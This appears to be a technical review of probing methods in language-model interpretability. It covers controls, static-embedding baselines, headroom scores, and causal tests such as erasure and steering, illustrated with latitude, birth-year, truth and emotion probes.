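A researcher could run a similar analysis on a language model by checking whether it tends to give wrong answers about the same cities whose latitude the probe gets wrong. That would be better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy alone. But the probe might still have found a copy of the information while the model used the original, and Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in brains. Their solution is to intervene. If the experimenter sets a feature's value herself, its usual causes no longer affect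 it, and any remaining relationship with the subject's choice must come from the feature's own influence.

Even then, she has to check what kind of influence the neurons have. Panzeri and colleagues call a population of neurons *instructive* if it supplies stimulus information that the animal uses, and *permissive* if it affects performance in some other way, such as by controlling attention. The MT lesion didn't show which role MT played, but stimulation gave strong evidence that it was instructive.

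### Which objections apply to a transformer?

Many complaints about decoding from brains concern scanners and don't apply to language models. In a brain scan, each voxel averages over neurons with different preferences, and blood vessels can add patterns of their own. In a language model, researchers can record every activation exactly, for any input. Lindsay (2022) notes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that complete recording also keeps researchers from blaming a confusing result on a region they didn't record.

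Exact recordings do not prevent statistical mistakes, however. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have a similar problem, since probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Someone who trains probes at every layer and token position, then reports only the best score, risks the same kind of false positive.

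The objection that linear classifiers are greedy applies fully to language models, and may be more serious there. Suppose one entry of the activation is 0.001 higher for northern cities than for southern ones. Noise would hide this difference in a brain recording, but a probe on a network can give that entry a weight of 1,000 and separate the cities perfectly. The difference may still be too small to affect anything the network does. Penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, makes it harder for a probe to use such small differences, but it wouldn't help with the ripe apples, where the decoder had picked up redness.

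The premise that the system itself reads its signals linearly is much better founded for transformers than for brains. Ivanova and colleagues point out that it is doubtful for real neurons, since many computations in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, are nonlinear. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) begin by taking a weighted sum of the rescaled residual stream, much as a linear probe does.

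This shows that the network *could* contain a component that reads what the probe reads, but it may not. For example, the made-up latitude probe has weights 10 and −5, but the only component in the next layer might have weights 1 and 2.

| City | Activation | Probe's prediction | Component's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (4, 1) | 55 | 6 |
| Mexico City | (1, 2) | 20 | 5 |
| Nairobi | (−1, 3) | −5 | 5 |

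The component gets the same input for Mexico City as for Nairobi. It wouldn't respond at all if someone moved an activation along the probe's direction, since 1×10 + 2×(−5) = 0. Latitude would be linearly decodable, but this component could make almost no use of it. Neuroscientists seldom know the strengths of all the connections out of a brain area, but every weight in a language model is available, so researchers can at least look for components that do read latitude.

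De-Wit and colleagues' objection about anatomy is also much weaker for language models. They doubted that any neuron in V2 could combine signals from all over V1, but each MLP neuron receives the whole residual stream at its token position. The objection still applies to probes that concatenate activations from several positions, because no single MLP neuron receives that combination and information can move between positions only through attention.

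Decoding is less informative in transformers than in the brain because a token's starting vector stays in the residual stream unless some layer removes it. The residual stream may therefore still contain something like the retina's output halfway through the network, alongside whatever the network has computed. A probe that succeeds in layer 40 may have found information that was already linearly decodable before layer 1.

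The lesson of the LIP experiment also applies to language models. Even exact recordings can't show whether a variable drives the output or is a side effect of something that does. This is far easier to test in a language model, though, because an experimenter can change a chosen part of an activation, leave the rest unchanged, and run the same input again.

### Matching the probe to the question

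Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing a probe to suit the purpose, because probes differ in what they can show. For some purposes they recommend *encoders*, which predict activations from a feature, although almost all probes of artificial networks have been decoders.

| Goal | Suitable probe |
|---|---|
| Find out whether activations predict a feature at all | a decoder, as complex as one likes |
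| Find out which of two sets of features matches the activations better | an encoder |
| Find activity to change in a causal experiment | either |
| Find out whether later parts of the network could easily extract a feature | a decoder that imitates those parts |
| Find out how the network arranges its information | either, restricted to the arrangement under test |

An encoder can be a useful check on a decoder, which can pick up even a small signal. Two sets of features may be equally decodable, but if one explains more of the variation in the activations, it is probably closer to what the network represents. For instance, latitude might be easy to decode from activations that vary mostly with a city's country. But the amount of variation a feature explains doesn't show how much the network uses it, because a network can depend heavily on a small signal.

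Gurnee and Tegmark's latitude probe achieves the first goal and, because it is linear, partly achieves the fourth. Ivanova and colleagues warn that researchers should explain why linearity suits their question rather than impose it out of habit. Nobody has shown systematically that simpler probes are more likely to find causally relevant features. Even a successful causal experiment may not show where a network uses the information. Deleting information about parts of speech from an early layer would harm the network's performance, but the network might do its grammatical processing several layers later.

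Lindsay instead proposes using artificial networks to test the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. She thinks neuroscientists have little evidence that these methods lead to correct explanations, because complex systems are "easy to find stories in". Her test is to apply a method to an artificial network, derive a hypothesis about how the network works, and run an experiment that could refute it. The network doesn't have to work like a brain, as long as it meets the method's assumptions. She considers it an advantage that nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, since researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it.

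One study of artificial networks has already found that the arrangement of activity patterns partly reflects features of a network that have nothing to do with its function. This is a problem for Ritchie and colleagues' remedy for the decoder's dictum, which relies on comparing such arrangements with behaviour. They also require the arrangement to predict the details of behaviour, which partly guards against the problem.

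### What single neurons add

Researchers have mostly used probes that combine many entries of an activation because single neurons in language models seemed uninterpretable, but those neurons may be easier to interpret than they seemed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or its negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

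Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two topics that have little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" for both.

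Researchers can split a linear probe's prediction into contributions from individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each MLP neuron adds its activation, *h*, times a fixed vector, *v*, to the residual stream. A linear probe on the stream with weights W therefore receives a contribution of *h* × (W·*v*) from each neuron in the layers before it. For example, if a neuron that responds to Scandinavian place names has an activation of 2 and W·*v* is 15, it adds 30 degrees to the predicted latitude. A probe could score well by adding up many such regional neurons, even if no neuron tracked latitude itself. Although the probe would still be a simple map from activations to latitude, a researcher who concluded that the network had a latitude scale might be describing the probe more than the network.

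Mixing many neurons is not enough reason to distrust a probe. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A probe that used only one of them would miss most of what the model relies on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) adds that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

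Shone and Dunlap also compared trained tools with neurons chosen for what they respond to and contribute. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This may be because the classifiers gained some of their accuracy from information that has little effect on behaviour, as one would expect if they are greedy.

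A neuron with a clear job may not matter, either. Lindsay describes several studies of artificial networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested neurons' roles by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers, much as researchers used muscimol to test the role of LIP.

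## How much of a probe's accuracy needs a world model?

The surface statistics of text contain a good deal of geography. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded latitude and longitude from Llama-2 and took this as evidence that language models learn more than surface statistics. To find out how much of the probe's accuracy requires more than those statistics, we have to measure how well the same kind of probe does with the statistics alone.

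### What Gurnee and Tegmark found

World places were one of six datasets. The others covered places in the United States, places in New York City, the death years of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. For the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the linear probe had an R² between 0.75 and 0.91 on every dataset except New York. Probes were more accurate on larger models, and within each model their accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate than linear ones, with an R² of 0.93 instead of 0.91 for world places.

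Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe might succeed by adding up regional features, even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's average latitude from its training labels and predict, say, 62°N for everywhere in Norway.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data and asked the probe to locate places there. They scored each prediction by the share of places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. When they left out one borough of New York at a time, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They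 called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features of its own, and acknowledged that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) order presidents' speeches by date using only the vectors that commercial embedding models return. They present this as another indication of grounded representations. One of their controls, applied to news articles, defines the time axis with randomly chosen texts. This can rule out noise, but not the possibility that the vectors reflect each period's vocabulary.

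### Random labels and untrained networks

Researchers worried about what probes learn by themselves long before these experiments. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

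| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe scored almost as high on the nonsense task as on the grammar task, so its high grammar score is little evidence about ELMo. This result is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which processed ELMo's starting word vectors with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from ELMo's training. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

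*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Researchers still use modified forms of the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate a model's successful intermediate states from its failed ones. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random successful state above a random failed one.

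Neither of the older controls helps much with latitude. The random-tag control relies on words that occur in both the training and the test data, whereas each place name occurs only once. A probe that memorised random latitudes for the training names could not apply them to new names. An untrained network can't test the rival explanation, that word statistics contain the geography, because it has learned no word statistics. The comparison needs something that has learned from text but doesn't process the name in context.

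### Why word statistics contain a map

Static word embeddings fit this description. Each word has one fixed vector, which reflects the words that tend to occur near it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why a linear probe should be able to read coordinates from these vectors.

They start from a table with one number for each pair of words:

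log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i × P_j is what it would be if the words were independent. If the names of two cities occur together eight times as often as they would if they were independent, their entry is log 8, or about 2.1. The vectors of a static embedding capture the main patterns in a table close to this one.

Now suppose the number for two places depends only on the distance between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that, if the places are evenly spaced, the entries of their vectors form waves across the map. The slowest waves, such as one that rises steadily from south to north, have the largest amplitudes. A linear probe can add up a few waves to estimate a position. For example, let position x run from −1 in the south to 1 in the north, and let two entries of each vector equal sin(πx/2) and sin(3πx/2). A probe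 with weights 0.81 and −0.09 predicts 0.51 for a place at 0.5, and 0.90 for a place at 1. More waves would make the predictions more accurate.

Real places are unevenly spaced, but the slow waves still appear when Karkada and colleagues compare the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings and in a language model. When they deleted all co-occurrences between the names of months, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August". They expect a similar argument to hold for geography, which would mean that the map doesn't require sentences that mention two places together.

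One could describe this result by saying that coordinates can be decoded from word counts alone, so decoding them shows nothing about a world model. Karkada and colleagues emphasise instead that a hidden variable, such as location or the time of year, shapes the counts, so a system that compresses the counts has recovered something about the world. The facts are the same under both descriptions. But a language model has to do better than word counts to meet Li and colleagues' condition for a *learned* world model.

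### The same probes on static embeddings

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much better linear probes do on Llama-2's activations than on static word vectors. Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, their train-test split, and the same kind of linear probe, but replaced the activations with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. Three standard sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 and 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, and Barenholtz replicated both results to within 0.01.

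Averaged word vectors can't separate the different meanings of a name. The vector for "Washington", for example, mixes a president, a state and a city. Barenholtz therefore added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained on the words around links to its article and on the other articles linked with it. The vector is still fixed, but it represents one particular place or person. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table covers only those items. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

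| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
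| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is too small to distinguish from chance. For places, Llama-2-7B is clearly better. Pythia has half the median error of the entity vectors but only matches their R², presumably because some of its errors are larger than theirs. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large ones can lower it substantially.

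Much of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Country alone accounts for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude, and century accounts for more than 99% of the variation in year of death. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country raises the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removes all detail within countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz argues that richer word associations should produce this pattern. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so the words that accompany them indicate the country but give little information about the location within it.

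Some of this pattern comes from the test itself, however. When 96% of the variation lies between countries, even perfectly accurate predictions would owe most of their R² to getting the country right. R² is therefore a coarse measure for detecting a map, and finer measures are more favourable to Llama-2. In one analysis, Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from country labels. The R² of a new probe fell to 0.01 or less, but the probe could still order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing everything that static embeddings could linearly predict lowered these correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2-7B's activations contain a fair amount of local geography that static embeddings don't account for linearly. Whether it comes from a map or from subtler associations is still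 open.

The hardest test left out a whole continent at a time, and every representation failed it. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. With the Americas missing, its median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. This is partly unfair, since a probe trained without American longitudes has to extrapolate. But other continents cover most of the Americas' latitudes, and Llama-2-7B's median error in latitude was still 27 degrees, compared with 19 for GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into ours. If so, the model could have coordinates even though the probe fails on a new continent, but the probe's success on familiar continents can't show that the model has a single coherent map of the globe. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history instead,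 the language models did slightly better than guessing (an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B), while the static vectors did worse.

The static vectors give some idea of what a probe can use. The words most typical of eastern places include British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those most typical of western places include the names of American universities. "Dengue" is typical of southern places. A preference for British spelling correlates with longitude, even though it isn't a map.

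Barenholtz's entity vectors show only that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance, and Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models. The comparison favored the entity vectors because Barenholtz in effect specified which place or person each name referred to, whereas a language model has to work that out. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place data. The largest language model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones may do something different.

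### Pain and emotions

The same question arises for claims about inner states, where it may matter more because people cite such results in debates about AI welfare. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction in activations that corresponds to pain. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 controls about fear, anger, bodily sensations and other things, each ending in "I feel:". They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, and removed the directions in which the controls varied most. In 25 language models, the resulting direction separated new pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00.

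Barenholtz used the same method with averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. A keyword baseline had reached only 0.73, so static vectors closed about half the gap. They also reproduced the relation between pain and fear. Measured against neutral sentences, the two directions are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.58 in the language models and 0.54 to 0.61 in the static vectors (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But the static vectors only weakly separated pain from intense *positive* experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), whereas the pain direction separated them in every language model.

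In a revised version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran static embeddings themselves and found nearly the same AUC, 0.84 to 0.88. They argue that this is the wrong property to compare, since any system that captures what sentences are about could separate the two sets. The language models' direction also responds more when a user mistreats the model than when a user describes their own suffering, by 1.03 standard deviations. In the static embeddings, which respond to words like "grief" regardless of who is grieving, the difference is between −0.44 and 0.30.

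Tagliabue and colleagues' best control compares conversations in which the user insults the model with ones in which the user says the same things about themselves, so that "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". When users insulted themselves, activation along the pain direction rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations. Wording alone can't explain that difference, so the models' activations reflect who is insulting whom. This is good evidence of something beyond word associations, though not necessarily of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that comparing mistreatment with users' suffering can't separate the model's own pain from that of whoever is about to speak. Steering models along the direction also changed what they did, which is a different kind of evidence that a static embedding can't reproduce or refute.

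Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with instructions never to name it. They found directions in Claude's activations that predicted the emotion. The ban on naming it was meant to ensure that the directions captured concepts and not words. Sofroniew and colleagues did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Directions built only from the emotion's name were right for 28% to 33%. A story about despair contains many other words associated with despair, so banning the word itself removes little of the evidence for the emotion. In a separate set of human-written comments, deleting every comment that contained an emotion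 word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

The original study included a test in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz couldn't repeat this test, which would be the hardest one for static vectors because an average of word vectors would barely change with the quantity.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Barenholtz compares two scores side by side. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale. The *floor* is the R² that one can reach using only some simple part of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The *ceiling* is the highest R² that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe's normalised score, U, is the share of the headroom that it covers:

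U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If T is the variable to predict and O is the simple information, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T). The fraction is the average share of T's variance that remains once O is known. The ceiling uses the same formula, with the full input in place of O.

For Gurnee and Tegmark's data, Garg computed the floor from spelling alone. A program counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and learned to predict coordinates from the counts. It might learn, for example, that "grad" suggests eastern Europe. This gave a floor of 0.61 for world places. Nobody can compute the true ceiling, since it depends on everything one could know about a place from its name, so Garg set it to 1. For Llama-2-70B:

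U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77

For New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probe's score was 0.36:

U = (0.36 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.03 / 0.67 ≈ 0.04

The floor for New York has a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37, so the probe did no better than predictions from spelling, partly because names there often include a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did relatively well on New York and suggested that bigger models might form detailed maps of cities. Better use of the clues in names would explain the improvement equally well.

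| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

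The raw scores for historical figures and for songs, films and books are similar, but the result for songs, films and books is much stronger because the spelling of their titles contains so few clues. These values of U are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes U too low if the true ceiling is lower, and a better program might find more clues in the spelling, which would raise the floor and reduce U.

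The ceiling matters most when a researcher compares scores on different data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which isn't given in the input. On new data with relatively more sampling noise, the R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less information about the weight, and the model recovered about the same share of it as before. Garg had generated the data and could calculate the exact limits. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82.

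### Truth and the user

Garg also computed floors for other published probes, including those for Othello boards and truth. Marks and Tegmark found directions in Llama-2 that separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a statement's wording predicts its truth barely better than chance. The exceptions are statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, where wording alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy, so a good probe score there shows almost nothing.

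Testing a probe on a subject it wasn't trained on removes most of this problem. When Garg trained the wording baseline on the statements about numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time. The published probes, trained and tested the same way, were right 97% of the time, which gives a U of 0.94. This result is much better evidence that the activations distinguish truth from falsehood in general.

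Not every transfer worked, though. A probe trained on statements about cities and tested on the same statements with "not" inserted was right 75% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model but only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, for the larger one. This suggests that the larger model's probe had found something that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but not in negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement about cities fixed the problem, and the probes reached 96% and 99% on negated translations.

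The claim about users has the weakest support. Chen and colleagues had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues by design. Because the classifier left so little room for improvement, U is unstable and means little. Garg concludes only that these accuracies can't show whether the model has a picture of its user. Testing that would require conversations that don't make the user's attributes obvious.

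### Do the two papers disagree?

Garg counts world coordinates among the claims that the text can't explain, while Barenholtz says that word associations explain most of the probe's performance on them. Both can be true because they use different baselines. Garg's baseline uses only the spelling of a name and what the probe's training data reveal about spelling. Barenholtz's uses vectors that were already trained on billions of words about those places.

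Putting Barenholtz's figures into Garg's formula, again with a ceiling of 1, shows how much U depends on the choice of floor. With the best of the averaged word vectors as the floor (0.59), Llama-2-7B has a U of about 0.71 for world places, almost the same as Garg's 0.70. With the entity vectors as the floor (0.79), which also reflect which entity a name refers to, U falls to about 0.5. For year of death, the entity vectors lower U from Garg's 0.46 to about 0.10.

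Garg describes the headroom above the spelling floor as what the model adds "through knowledge from its training or through computation". A high U therefore shows that Llama-2 has learned something about places that their names don't reveal. It doesn't show what form that knowledge takes, and Barenholtz's results suggest that much of it could be associations between words. For New York, we can't conclude even that the model has learned something the names don't reveal.

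Barenholtz recommends distinguishing a map from associations by testing items for which the two predict different answers, such as a place whose name suggests the wrong part of the world. Moscow, Idaho, would be one example. Both authors also say that their methods can't show whether a model uses the information a probe reads.

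## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe reads?

To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers run the network on an input, edit an activation partway through, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the network uses the variable, the output should change in the way one would expect from the variable's meaning.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran such tests on birth years. They gave Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token should be the digit for the decade. From the probability P(d) of each digit d, they computed the *expected decade*:

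E[d] = Σ d × P(d)

If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the expected decade is 2.3. The edited activation, at the last token of the name in layer 8, has 4,096 entries.

With invented activations of only two entries, one can do the whole test by hand. The actress Nina Foch, born in 1924, has the activation (2, 1), and Scarlett Johansson, born in 1984, has (4, 7). A probe with the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) predicts the decade as 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, which gives 2 for Foch and 8 for Johansson. The later layers might compute the decade in the same way. But they might instead compute 5 − 2.4a₁ + 1.8a₂, which also gives 2 and 8. The probe's predictions are equally good in both cases, but edits along v have different effects:

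| | Activation | Output if the network computes 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ | Output if it computes 5 − 2.4a₁ + 1.8a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foch, unedited | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Foch, decade erased along v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 2 |
| Foch, pushed one decade later | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 2 |
| Foch, with Johansson's value along v | (5.6, 5.8) | 8 | 2 |

### Erasure

Erasure removes the information about a variable and checks whether the model gets worse at a task that might need it. It resembles a lesion, or silencing neurons with muscimol. The simplest version gives every activation the same value along v:

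a' = a − (v·a − m)v

Here m is the average of v·a over all the people in the data. If m is 5, a network that reads v will put everyone in the 1950s.

One such edit is rarely enough. Erasing along v moves Foch to (3.8, 3.4) and Johansson to (2.2, 4.6), so a new probe could still tell them apart. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and continues until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

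In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information BERT, an early language model, needs to predict words. When BERT can see the word at a position, it names that word correctly 94% of the time. After they erased detailed part-of-speech information from the final activations, accuracy fell to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56%, so they concluded that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Linear probes could also tell where phrases end with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

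INLP removed 585 directions to erase parts of speech, and BERT's activations have only 768 entries. An edit that large probably destroys much else. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the smallest edit that does the job. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. For a number such as birth year, the equivalent condition is that no entry of the activation has any covariance with the year. Among all linear edits (with a constant) that meet the condition, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

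a' = a − S⁺PS(a − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the variable, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. When the variable is a single number, this is equivalent to fitting an ordinary linear probe and subtracting from each entry of the activation the part that can be predicted from the probe's output. For example, if an entry tends to be 0.5 higher for each decade later the probe predicts, LEACE subtracts 1.5 from that entry for a person whose predicted date is three decades later than average.

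Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with three methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. These are their results for the 45 detailed part-of-speech tags:

| Method | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
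|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In this replication, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The two more precise methods do support the claim that it does, but they reduce accuracy by about 23 to 29 percentage points, far less than the 82 in the original study.

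LEACE changes a model's activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information throughout LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Guessing from word frequencies alone would give 2.66, so Pythia-12B probably lost more than part-of-speech information.

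If erasure lowers performance more than random removal does, the network depends on something in the erased directions, but that something may only correlate with the target. For example, erasing birth year would also remove much of the activations' information about year of death. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer variant, SPLINCE, which erases one variable while preserving the activations' covariance with another that the task requires.

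A negative result is harder to interpret. The network might read the variable nonlinearly, which LEACE does not prevent, or it might have finished using it in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest the second explanation for phrase boundaries.

Erasing a variable also lets one predict only that performance will fall. Giving it a new value allows a more specific prediction, and such edits seem to work better. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues edited BERT's activations for sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". They trained separate probes to check whether an edit changed the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and left that of the other noun ("keys") alone. By this measure, switching singular to plural was more reliable than erasure in every layer. The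 measure relies on probes, but the edits that scored higher also had larger effects on BERT's answers.

### Steering

Steering pushes an activation along a direction:

a' = a + γv

γ sets the size of the push, and a negative γ reverses its direction. In the two-entry example, γ = 1 should shift the prediction one decade later. The nearest counterpart in neuroscience is stimulating neurons in MT that prefer one direction of motion.

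Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B when Karl Popper was born. Without steering, it correctly answered 1902. As they steered it more strongly along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Steering it the opposite way gave 1882. They scored each direction by the rank correlation between the steering strength and the year in the answer.

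A rank correlation checks only the order of the answers. A direction that moved Popper's birth from 1902 to 1903 and then 1904 would get a perfect score, even if each push should have added a decade. Emneby and colleagues therefore also check the amount. If f is the original value, δ is the intended change, and g gives the correct output for any value, then

intervention loss = average of (output after the edit − g(f + δ))²

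When we shift Foch one decade later, g(f + δ) is 3, so an output of 3 adds nothing to the loss and an output of 2 adds 1. A direction is called *intervention-faithful* to the extent that this loss is low.

If steering fails, the network may not use the direction, but the edit may also have been too small, or later layers may have undone its effect. Heinzerling and Inui edited five consecutive layers and up to four tokens at once to make later layers less likely to undo the edit.

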